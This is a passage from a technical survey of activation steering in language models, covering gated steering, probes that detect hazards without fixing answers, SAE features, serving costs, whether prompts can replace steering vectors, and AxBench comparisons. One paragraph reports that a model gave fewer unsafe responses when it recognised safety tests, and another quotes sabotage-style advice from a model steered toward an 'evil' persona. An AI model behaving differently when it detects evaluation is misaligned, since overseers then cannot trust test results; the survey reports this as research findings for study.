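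This result means that a gate that selects tokens can be less accurate, but it doesn't remove the need for a gate that selects prompts, because all the toxicity prompts in the experiment needed steering. Adding a refusal vector to a random half of the tokens would probably still make a model refuse requests for recipes.

By November, the group had tested whether a better choice of tokens beats chance. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, fixed the share of tokens that each gate could steer, and kept the direction, layer and strength the same. Their simple gate steers a token if its activation lies too far from the desired behaviour:

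g(h) = 1 if h·u ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

Here u points towards the desired behaviour, and the researchers set τ so that the gate uses up its allowance. This gate can't tell a brief lapse from a text that has been going wrong for several sentences. Their other gate keeps a running record. If s is the token's alignment with u, measured in standard deviations from its usual value, and s* is the target, then the present shortfall is e = s* − s. The record ē is a weighted average of past and present shortfalls:

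ē = (1 − β) × (previous ē) + βe

The gate then steers with probability

p = p₀ + κ₁e + κ₂ē,

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose p₀ is 0.2, κ₁ is 0.1, κ₂ is 0.2 and β is 0.5. If a text that was on target falls short by 1, ē becomes 0.5 and the probability of steering rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If the shortfall stays at 1, ē approaches 1 and the probability approaches 0.5.

Steering one token changes the activations that the gate reads at the next, so a badly tuned gate could swing back and forth between too much steering and too little. Eshraghi and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which a share φ of the alignment carries over from each token to the next, and steering adds a fixed amount r. Without steering, alignment settles at s₀. With the gate, the average shortfall settles at

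((1 − φ)(s* − s₀) − rp₀) / (1 − φ + r(κ₁ + κ₂)).

Raising κ₂ shrinks the shortfall but never removes it. The paper proves that the system is stable if rκ₁ is at most φ and rκ₂ stays below a limit, which is higher for gates with longer memories. The proof covers only the simplified model, so it can guide the choice of settings but doesn't guarantee how a real language model will behave.

In tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, both gates changed toxicity, fear and sadness more than the random gate did. With the smallest allowances, their effect was two to three times as large as the random gate's. The gates' effects became more similar as the allowance grew. With an allowance of about half the tokens, the gate with memory kept 89–92% of the full effect on fear and sadness.

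The choice of tokens also affected fluency. On ordinary instructions, with the toxicity vector applied to half the tokens, perplexity in Gemma 2 2B was 30.2 for the random gate, 24.5 for the simple gate and 23.9 for the gate with memory. It was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 when every token was steered. A random gate achieves most of the reduction in toxicity, but a gate that reads the activation harms fluency less and requires one extra multiplication per number. Adding memory helps less, and in the same test two other language models, acting as judges, rated the simple gate's answers as highly as those from the gate with memory, or slightly higher.

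### When the model has the information but still gets the answer wrong

All these methods rest on the assumption that if a problem can be detected in the activations, a suitable change to them will fix it. In March 2026, Basu, Patel and colleagues tested this assumption in *Interpretability without actionability*, using medical triage, the task of recognising which patients need urgent attention. They used 400 short cases, of which 144 were hazards. A doctor wrote 200 of the cases, including 132 of the hazards. The other 200, which included 12 hazards, were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme. Three doctors independently judged every case.

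The researchers tested Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 labelled concepts that a user can set to chosen values, and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary chat model. Each model wrote free-text answers, which software searched for words that signalled urgency. By this measure, Steerling-8B detected 51 of the 144 hazards and Qwen detected 65.

Linear probes on Qwen's activations did much better. The probe at layer 23 had an AUROC of 0.982, meaning a randomly chosen hazard had a 98.2% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. The worst layer scored 0.954. The probes used only activations from the prompt, so this information was available before the model wrote its first word.

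Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards in four ways:

- In Steerling-8B, they set the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard to various values.
- In Qwen, they trained an SAE at layer 14, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and clamped the top 20 to their average values on hazards that the model had detected.
- They looked for the layer where the rankings of words such as "emergency" differed most between detected and missed hazards. This was layer 22, where they added the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards.
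- They added the same kind of difference at layer 23, where the probe worked best.

The table shows how many missed hazards each intervention corrected and how many previously detected hazards the model then missed. The Steerling-8B figures cover only the invented cases.

| Intervention | Corrected | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to high natural values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
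| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, SAE features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the hazard concepts in Steerling-8B did no better than changing random ones. In Qwen, the best setting corrected 24% of the missed hazards but made the model miss 6% of those it had detected. It left 60 hazards undetected, although nearly all hazards seemed to be identifiable from the model's activations.

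These figures probably overstate the gap between what the probe detected and what the model wrote. The word search missed answers that recommended urgent action in the third person, such as contacting the patient's doctor. A better search raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%, so about 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards may not have been missed. Steering could correct those answers only by changing their wording. The probe's score may also be too high. Most hazards were in the invented cases and most harmless cases were real messages, so a probe that could only tell invented cases from real ones would score about 0.83.

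The interventions also had weaknesses. The SAE was trained on only 62,662 activations, and an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token, whereas the Qwen team's own SAEs allow 50 or 100. Clamping its features changed no answers, even at double the target values. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, but the change may have been too small. The layer 23 vector worked best at the highest strength they tried, so a higher strength might have corrected more answers. But they computed the vector from the same hazards they tested it on, so it would probably do worse on new patients.

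None of the four interventions used the probe as a gate. The study therefore shows that a nearly perfect probe reading doesn't by itself supply a vector that corrects the answer. A gate could have prevented the vector from being applied to harmless messages, but it couldn't have made the vector work on the 60 hazards where the vector failed.

### When the feature has the right value but little effect

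Steering can also fail because the chosen feature has little influence on the behaviour, even when its value is set accurately. In October 2026, Che and Li examined this with two published SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. One, the direction described earlier, is more active on people and films unfamiliar to the model, and the other is more active on familiar ones. Both were reasonable detectors, with AUROC scores of 0.874 and 0.745.

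The researchers first steered with the unknown-entity feature as its discoverers had, from the entity's name to the end of the prompt. The model declined to answer 79% of questions, up from 33% without steering. When they set the feature only at the last token of the name, a value near the top of its natural range raised the share declined by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. A value far beyond that range raised it by 12.0 points.

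Researchers tested the known-entity feature by asking the same question with a common name and a rare one, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for a video game. Across 500 such pairs, the model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole activation from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered nearly all of this, raising accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. That value came directly from the common-name prompt, so a better estimate would not have helped, because the useful information was elsewhere in the activation.

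This wasn't true of every direction. For each pair of a known and an unknown entity, Che and Li copied a value from the unknown-entity prompt into the known-entity prompt. They measured how much of the natural difference in declining to answer this reproduced:

| What they copied | Share of the difference reproduced |
|---|---|
| Unknown-entity SAE feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 |
| Known-entity SAE feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 |
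| Difference-of-averages direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 |
| Difference-of-averages direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 |

In Llama, setting one direction to its natural value was almost enough to produce the behaviour. But copying the known-entity value into the unknown-entity prompt removed only 7% of the difference, so the model seems to have other ways to produce the behaviour. A direction can therefore work well for adding a behaviour but poorly for removing it.

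The method of writing the value into the activation also matters. In a much smaller model, the researchers copied 147 SAE features that help it choose between "is" and "are". Adding the features' decoder directions reproduced 95% of the natural difference. A more elaborate method made the SAE encoder's output match the requested values almost exactly, but reproduced only 80%. Later layers read the whole activation, not the encoder's output, so matching that output more closely can make the behaviour less accurate. It is therefore worth copying the feature's natural value between a few pairs of prompts before building a gate. If the behaviour barely changes, the problem is the feature or the way of writing it, and a more accurate gate won't solve it.

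### Predicting a wrong answer before it appears

An early warning may still be useful when steering can't reliably correct an answer. In the clinical study, the direction used at layer 23 also separated the hazards Qwen would detect from those it would miss, with an AUROC of 0.814. This is weak evidence that one can predict the model's mistakes, because the researchers measured the separation on the same 144 hazards they had used to compute the direction. With 3,584 numbers in each activation and so few cases, even random labels could produce some separation.

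The hazard probe is a better basis for a warning because the researchers tested it on cases outside its training data. If the probe detects a hazard and the model's answer contains no urgent advice, the software can pass the case to a person. Basu and colleagues propose this as an alternative to automatic correction. This approach requires reading the model's activations but not changing them.

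## What access does steering need, and can a prompt reach the same internal states?

To steer a model while it answers, a program needs the chosen layer's output for every token it steers, the steering vector or the SAE's weights, and a way to run its own code during the forward pass. A gate that reads one layer and steers another needs access to both layers.

Having the model's weights is not quite enough for steering, because software that runs models for many users is built for speed and may not give access to activations. vLLM, a popular open-source program of this kind, has no built-in way to read or change them. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that adds this ability. A configuration file sets the layers, vector, strength and steering method, and the operator can override all four for a single request. Each file works only for the model it was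 written for.

### What steering costs to run

Adding a prepared steering vector takes very little computation. If an activation has n numbers, adding the vector at one layer takes n additions per token. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) puts the layer's own work at about 24n² operations per token, leaving aside attention to earlier tokens. With n at 4,096, the vector adds 4,096 operations to about 403 million. A steering prompt of 100 tokens takes more computation than the vector, about 1.6 million operations per layer for each new token, because the model keeps attending to the extra tokens.

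The measured slowdown is much larger than you would expect from these figures. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) added steering to vLLM and timed a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used vectors of zeros so that steering would not change the length of the answers. The table gives tokens per second for answers of up to 2,048 tokens.

| Steering | One request at a time | Many requests together |
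|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 58.6 | 7,244 |
| All layers | 56.8 | 7,074 |
| Three vectors in all layers | 52.3 | 6,854 |

Steering every layer therefore reduced speed by 16% for a single request and 6.5% for a full batch. Most of the slowdown must come from the software, since the additions take almost no time, and the percentage would probably be smaller in a larger model. Two older steering tools that don't run on vLLM reached only 317 and 653 tokens per second in the batch test.

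Clamping an SAE feature can take more computation than adding a vector, depending on the type of SAE. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the program can compute one feature's value from that feature's own encoder weights. With TopK, it has to compute every feature's value to check whether the chosen one is among the k largest. For 65,536 features and activations of 4,096 numbers, this takes about 537 million operations per token, more than the layer itself takes.

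The SAE also has to match the model and layer being steered. Neuronpedia lists the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B as separate models. A developer who updates a model should expect to recompute its steering vectors and perhaps retrain its SAEs.

Steering can also use more memory. The software stores the keys and values that attention computed for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. A vector added at layer 20 changes the keys and values in every later layer, so those stored for a steered text differ from those stored for the same text without steering.

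This matters when requests share stored results. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) explains that vLLM can reuse the results for a common opening, such as a long system prompt. It recognises the opening by computing a short code from each block of text (16 tokens by default). If the code depends only on the text, it is the same with or without steering. An operator who steers the prompt's tokens therefore has to keep steered and unsteered results apart, or one user's vector could affect another user's answer. Steering can also be lost. In the set-up behind *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), vLLM left out the steering whenever it recomputed stored results, so the researchers had to watch for this.

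Different users may also want different vectors at the same moment. *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of ten customer groups that each want a different level of conciseness and technical detail. vLLM combines tokens from many requests into one forward pass, so the steering code has to track which tokens belong to which request. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in published in a UK government repository, looks up where each request's tokens begin and end and adds that request's vector only to those tokens. When a model is spread over several graphics processors that each hold a copy of the activation, the plug-in has to change every copy.

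Steering doesn't always require access at every generated token. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, let the model read the prompt normally and then changed the stored keys K and values V once, at the prompt's last token in each layer:

K′ = K + c₁S₁ and V′ = V + c₂S₂

S₁ and S₂ are differences of averages, computed from keys and values instead of residual-stream activations. c₁ and c₂ set their strengths. Every later token attends to the changed entries, so the effect lasts without further intervention. The method was meant to make small models reason step by step. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.3% on a set of science questions but fell from 68.5% to 67.2% on school mathematics. The method still needs white-box access, but only once per prompt.

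### Who has this access

Anyone who can run an open-weight model can steer it, so the limit for most people is hardware. This now includes very large models. *vLLM-Lens* has run on the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 using 16 graphics processors. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* describes modifying an inference server to collect 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-parameter model, and to steer it in the middle of its reasoning.

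Only the developer of a closed model has this access, while customers have black-box access. The blogger Goedecke points out that only OpenAI could find steering vectors for GPT-5.5 or offer them to others.

Developers can use their access to check whether a model behaves well in a safety test only because it recognises the test. According to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in Anthropic's standard safety tests. When Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being evaluated, unsafe behaviour became more common, reaching 8% in one trial with a particular steering vector. An outside auditor could repeat this only if Anthropic gave them access.

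A hosted service lets people steer a model without holding its weights. The user chooses a feature or uploads a vector, sets a strength, and receives the steered text, while the service changes the activations. Neuronpedia offers this for chat and reasoning models through its website and an API. It lists about 40 open models, from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though steering may not be available for all of them. The service was active as of 9 November 2026, when its blog, *The Residual Stream* (2026), announced data on 8.6 million neurons. In *Introducing*, Neuronpedia's creator, Lin (2026), announced an open-source release of the site's steering engine, which should make it easier for others to set up similar services.

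Commercial services have been less stable. Goodfire launched Ember, an interface for steering models such as Llama 3.3 70B with SAE features, but had deprecated its SAE demo and API by February 2026. Some companies build their own tools instead. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) describes one that Ramp, a financial technology company, built on Gemma 3 27B after trying 1,280 combinations of settings.

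Steering is possible only if the computer running the model is set up to allow it. Someone who can only send text would have to find a prompt with the same effect.

### Why almost no steered activation has a prompt

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu ask whether any prompt can produce exactly the same activation as steering. The function they consider takes a prompt and returns the activation at a chosen layer and token. It is surjective if every point in the activation space comes from some prompt.

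Prompts are countable: because the vocabulary is finite, we can put them all in a numbered list, starting with those of one token, then those of two tokens, and so on. We can list the activations they produce in the same order. An activation made of real numbers has uncountably many possible values, and any countable set of these values has zero volume. This is because we can put a ball of volume ε/2 around the first point on the list, ε/4 around the second, ε/8 around the third, and so on. The balls cover every point on the list, but their total volume is at most ε, which can be as small as we like.

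Now suppose that a prompt gives the activation a and someone adds a vector v. Another prompt gives the same result only if its activation a′ satisfies

a′ = a + v,

so v would have to equal a′ − a exactly. There are only countably many such differences. A vector drawn at random from a normal distribution, for example, has probability zero of being one of them. Mathematicians describe an outcome with probability one as happening "almost surely", so a randomly shifted activation almost surely has no prompt.

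People compute real steering vectors from the model's own activations, so the vectors aren't random. If v = a₊ − a₋ is the difference between two prompts' activations, adding v to a₋ gives exactly a₊, which a prompt can produce. The theorem for differences of averages therefore requires at least two prompts on each side.

For this case, Mishra and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the model's weights, Θ, as the random quantity. If r is the activation from the steered prompt and r′ the one from the candidate replacement, they define

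g(Θ) = ‖r′(Θ) − (r(Θ) + v(Θ))‖².

This is zero only if the candidate produces the steered activation. If the network uses smooth functions such as GELU, g is real-analytic, meaning it equals its power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Finding one setting of the weights where g is not zero rules out the first case, and the paper builds such settings by hand. In the simplest one, every weight is zero except those that record a token's position, so the activation depends only on position.

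When the weights are drawn at random, the probability of a match is then zero for any given pair of prompts. There are only countably many pairs, so the probability that at least one of them matches is also zero. The paper relies on earlier work to extend the result from random weights to trained ones. It also proves that if someone chooses v to force a match at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next.

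The proof assumes that the example prompts on each side don't all have the same token at any position. Chat prompts normally break this assumption because they begin with identical formatting tokens. A different choice of weights may well repair the proof, and the simpler argument for random vectors doesn't need the assumption.

### Searching for the missing prompt

The researchers also looked for prompts directly. They steered three small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, with a persona vector, a difference of averages for a character trait, in this case "evil". The ten test prompts were ordinary questions, such as how to get ahead quickly in a career. Steering changed the Llama model's advice from setting clear goals to sabotage, and its output included "don't waste your time on mediocre people".

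A method called SipIt recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one gives the recorded activation, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. This works because an activation depends only on the current token and those before it. For a prompt of N tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, the search takes at most N × |V| attempts, whereas trying whole prompts would take up to |V|^N.

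SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations in all three models. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every prompt in every model because no token came close to matching. When the researchers instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and that prompt produced the unsteered answer. In the career example, the reconstruction was identical to the original question.

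The distances show that the activations missed an exact match by more than a tiny amount. But the search compares the first steered activation only with activations at the first position, so it can't rule out a longer prompt that reaches a similar activation at a later position.

### What an exact mismatch leaves open

The theorem covers only exact equality, so the mismatch can be arbitrarily small. It applies to a steering strength of one billionth as well as to a strength of 1, although the weaker push would almost never change the answer. A model's output probabilities change continuously with its activations, so a prompt that produced close enough activations would have nearly the same effect. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close prompts can come to future work.

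Computers also store activations with finite precision. If an activation has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, it has at most 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 2^67,900 prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of them must share an activation. The argument from volume therefore no longer rules out a prompt that produces a particular steered activation, though such a prompt may not exist. The proof doesn't cover quantization (storing numbers with fewer bits), but the researchers found the same pattern in a version of the Llama model with 4-bit weights.

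Similar behaviour can also come from different activations. In another test, the researchers put a steered answer into the prompt and told the Llama model to copy it. The model reproduced the text word for word, but its activations didn't match those under steering. Prompting is therefore enough for someone who only wants that text.

### Steering as a change in prior belief

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) find from models' behaviour that steering and prompting are partly interchangeable. They compare steering with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. In their account, the model has a degree of belief that a concept applies, such as that it should answer as a narcissist would. Steering changes the prior belief, the one held before seeing any examples,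 and each example adds evidence.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives the central equation:

log o = am + b + γN^(1−α)

Here o is the odds that the model follows the concept, m is the steering strength, and N is the number of examples. The constant b is the log-odds without steering or examples, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and α describe how evidence builds up. If α is above zero, each further example adds less than the one before. The formula for logistic probes converts these log-odds into a probability.

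The steering term follows from the linear representation hypothesis. If a probe computes a concept's log-odds from the activation h as w·h + k, then adding m units of a direction d to h changes the log-odds by m(w·d), whatever the prompt.

Suppose that b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The equation then gives these probabilities:

| Examples in the prompt | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
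|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Four examples have the same effect as steering at strength 1, and sixteen have the same effect as strength 2. In general, the number of examples that replaces a positive strength m, starting from an empty prompt, is

N = (am / γ)^(1/(1−α)).

The equation also gives the point where the behaviour becomes more likely than not. Near that point, a small change in steering or in the number of examples can change the behaviour abruptly.

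Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Three sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two covered nihilistic beliefs. "Yes" fitted the persona in half of the questions, so the model couldn't succeed by always agreeing. The researchers paired 25 example counts, from 0 to 128, with 33 steering strengths, and averaged the results for each pairing over 100 random sets of examples. They computed each steering vector as the difference between average activations.

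They fitted the constants with some of the strengths left out, then predicted the model's answers at those strengths. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98. It was also 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. Predicted and actual crossing points correlated at 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, and at 0.91 in Qwen. The equation worked less well for traits the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science, where the correlation was 0.87.

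These fits are good, but the test was fairly easy. The strengths left out usually lay between strengths used in the fit, and the researchers fitted the constants separately for each set of questions. The results therefore support using the equation to interpolate within a known behaviour, but a new behaviour would need new measurements. The equation also describes averages, so it may be wrong about any single prompt.

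It also holds only for moderate steering, at strengths of about −3 to 3 for the three personality traits and −1.5 to 1.5 for the nihilistic beliefs. At much larger strengths, the answers approached an even split between "yes" and "no", however many examples the prompt contained. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

Steering adds a constant to the log-odds. Either a changed prior or a fixed piece of extra evidence would do the same, and the data don't show which description is right. The finding that matters for control, therefore, is that the two effects are additive.

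### Replacing a vector with a prompt

The belief equation predicts that enough examples can replace a moderate steering vector, at least in its effect on the average probability of a behaviour. It is less clear what would replace steering with a negative strength, because all the examples in the experiments supported the target concept. Examples of the opposite behaviour are the obvious candidate.

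Under the non-surjectivity theorem, the replacement will almost surely produce different activations. Mishra and colleagues call the belief account a useful abstraction but argue that examples and steering work differently inside the model. Both predictions can be true, because many different activations give the same probability of "yes". For instance, if the log-odds of "yes" are twice the first number of an activation, then (1, 0) and (1, 5) give the same probability.

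If a developer makes a model misbehave by steering it during a safety test, that alone doesn't show that a user could do the same with a prompt. But the theorem doesn't rule out such a prompt, so the developer has to test prompts separately.

Someone who only wants a certain kind of answer can compare the answers produced by the prompt and the vector, and the model's internal states don't need to match exactly. But a developer who also runs a probe or a gate on the activations should recheck its threshold after replacing a vector with a prompt, because the same answers may now come with different readings.

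## How does steering compare with prompting and fine-tuning in tests?

The best-known test of steering against prompting and fine-tuning is AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), mentioned in the section on sparse autoencoders. It compared 12 ways of making a model write about a given concept, and prompting was the most effective.

### How AxBench works

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features in two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, sampling 500 labels for each of two layers in each model. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote answers that included the concept for 72 ordinary instructions, and the Gemma model answered 72 other instructions normally. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so the 144 examples for a concept cost less than a cent.

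AxBench tests detection and steering separately. In the detection test, each method scores how strongly a concept is present in new passages. The measure is AUROC, on which random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Some passages are deliberately hard, such as one about a bank that lends money when the concept is river banks.

In the steering test, the steered model answers ten everyday instructions in at most 128 tokens each. GPT-4o-mini then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), relating to the instruction (I) and reading fluently (F). The score is the harmonic mean,

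3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, while a fluent and relevant answer that ignores the concept scores 0. If a method has an adjustable strength, the researchers pick the best of 14 strengths for each concept on five of the instructions and report the score on the other five.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small check of this judge, in which five people each rated 30 answers. The judge's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.58, and the human ratings correlated with one another at 0.57. Because this agreement is modest, the score of a single answer is not very reliable, but averages over hundreds of concepts are more dependable.

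To test prompting, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write a prompt for each concept telling the model to include it, and they put this prompt before the instruction. They also tested three methods that they classed as fine-tuning. One retrained all the weights, and another, LoRA, trained a small addition to some of them. The third, LoReFT, trained a small edit to the activations of the prompt's tokens at four layers without changing the weights, so it is steering in this report's sense.

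Wu and colleagues also introduced a method of their own, ReFT-r1, which learns one direction w for both detection and steering. During training, it changes each activation to

h′ = h + āw,

where ā is the average of the eight largest values of w·h in the text, with negative values counted as zero. Training adjusts w to make the example answers more likely. Afterwards, one adds w at a chosen strength, like any other steering vector.

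### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

The table shows the average AUROC over all four layers and the average steering score for each model, on a scale from 0 to 2. The researchers retrained all the weights only in the smaller model and for only 20 concepts.

| Method | Detection | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
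| Retraining all weights | – | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

On detection, the difference of averages, the probe and ReFT-r1 were statistically tied for first. Prompting, which here meant asking GPT-4o-mini to rate each passage, was close behind. A classifier that only counted words was also close, with 0.914, which suggests that many of the concepts are easy to spot from vocabulary.

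The activation methods beat prompting more clearly when only about 1% of the passages contained the concept, as might happen in real text. Wu and colleagues measured detection with F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the passages that contain the concept and flags few others. The difference of averages scored 0.71–0.79 and prompting 0.44–0.49, depending on the layer.

Good detection did not lead to good steering. The probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, which fits the earlier evidence that the best direction for detecting a feature is often a poor one for steering. Similarly, using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature raised the SAE's detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score.

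Prompting scored much higher in the larger model, while the difference of averages scored the same in both. Results also varied a lot between concepts, which the average scores don't show. The difference of averages beat the labelled SAE feature on only 59% of concepts, counting ties as half, while prompting beat it on 94.5%. For every steering method, higher strengths made the answers less relevant to the instruction, so a method that needs high strength to bring in the concept loses points for relevance.

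### Choosing better SAE features

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain some of the weak SAE results. Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions tend to name individual words. Arad and colleagues improved the results by filtering features by output score, but at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B the remaining features still scored about half as much as prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with human ones. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured the share of each post's tokens on which each SAE feature was active, and tested how well that share predicted each tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best-matching feature-tag pairs.

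Clamping these features in Gemma-2-9B gave much better scores than AxBench reported for SAEs. Scores for several forums roughly matched AxBench's LoRA score. They were still below prompting's, though the gap was mostly gone when only the concept part of the score was counted. The remaining difference must therefore come from relevance and fluency, and Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "controlled damage".

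The LoRA comparison is weaker than it sounds. LoRA had scored lower in the 9B model than in the 2B model, and well below LoReFT, so it was a weak baseline. Its score also came from AxBench's concepts, while the SAE scores came from Stack Exchange tags. The tags seem to be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them.

This approach also brings back the need for labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to reduce. AxBench had already tried choosing features with labelled examples, without success, but its task was harder because it started from a concept and had to use the best feature it could find for it. Jørgensen and Hansen started from thousands of features and many tags, and kept the pairs that matched best. A developer who wants a more polite model starts from a concept, as AxBench did, and the SAE may have no good feature for politeness.

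In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three small models to test whether more interpretable SAEs steer better, which would help in choosing which ones to try. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 active features per token to about 820. The researchers measured interpretability by having a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. They measured steering with AxBench's score.

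They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of SAE pairs that both rankings order the same way minus the share that they order differently. It came to 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared in those with hundreds of active features.

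Wang and colleagues then chose features by how much strengthening each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. If p₁ to pₖ are the k largest probabilities, they computed

C = −(log p₁ + … + log pₖ) / k

with and without the feature, and kept the features with the largest change in either direction. Steering scores were on average 52.5% higher than with features chosen by output score. Among the selected features, interpretability no longer predicted steering at all, perhaps partly because the selection had left less variation to predict. The test needs no labelled examples, but it finds features that do something, and a person still has to work out what.

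### Training the steering vector

AxBench's results for steering vectors also depended heavily on how the researchers trained them. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced a method called Reference-free Preference Steering, or RePS. It learns from pairs of answers to the same instruction x, one with the concept (y⁺) and one without it (y). While the vector is being added, training tries to raise

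D = (β / |y⁺|) log p(y⁺ | x) − (1 / |y|) log p(y | x),

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. The steered model should therefore prefer the answer with the concept. The weight β is at least 1, and it is larger when the unsteered model finds y⁺ much less likely than y. A matching term trains the model to prefer y when the vector's direction is removed from the activations. Each concept needs 72 pairs.

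The table compares the resulting vectors with prompting. For each Gemma-2 model, it uses the better of the two layers. The "ordinary" vector comes from training that only makes the answers with the concept more likely.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, ordinary | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
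| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

The scores for the Gemma-3 models come from fewer concepts and longer answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. In each of the three larger models, the RePS vector reached 82–83% of the prompting score. At the less favourable layer of Gemma-2-9B, it reached only 58%.

The preference objective in RePS accounts for only part of the improvement. In AxBench, a vector trained in the ordinary way scored 0.024 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B. In the newer tests, the ordinary vector scored 0.788 at the same layer. The main changes were a more thorough search for training settings and randomly varied steering strengths during training. RePS added about another 0.10. A low score for one version of a steering method is therefore poor evidence of what the method can do.

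Newer methods have outscored prompting on some AxBench tests. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains an intervention to imitate the changes a prompt makes to the activations. The best version, A-PSR, acts at every layer and varies its strength from token to token. It scored higher than prompting and LoRA at layer 20 of both Gemma-2 models. When Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 50 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, A-PSR raised the overall score by 1.18, compared with 1.03 for prompting.

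All the trained methods need labelled examples, but some need more than others. In a separate test with only 24 examples per concept, Yang and colleagues found that A-PSR still raised the 9B model's overall score by 0.91, compared with 0.23 for ReFT-r1 and 0.09 for LoRA. Prompting raised it by 1.06 with no examples.

### What steering costs elsewhere

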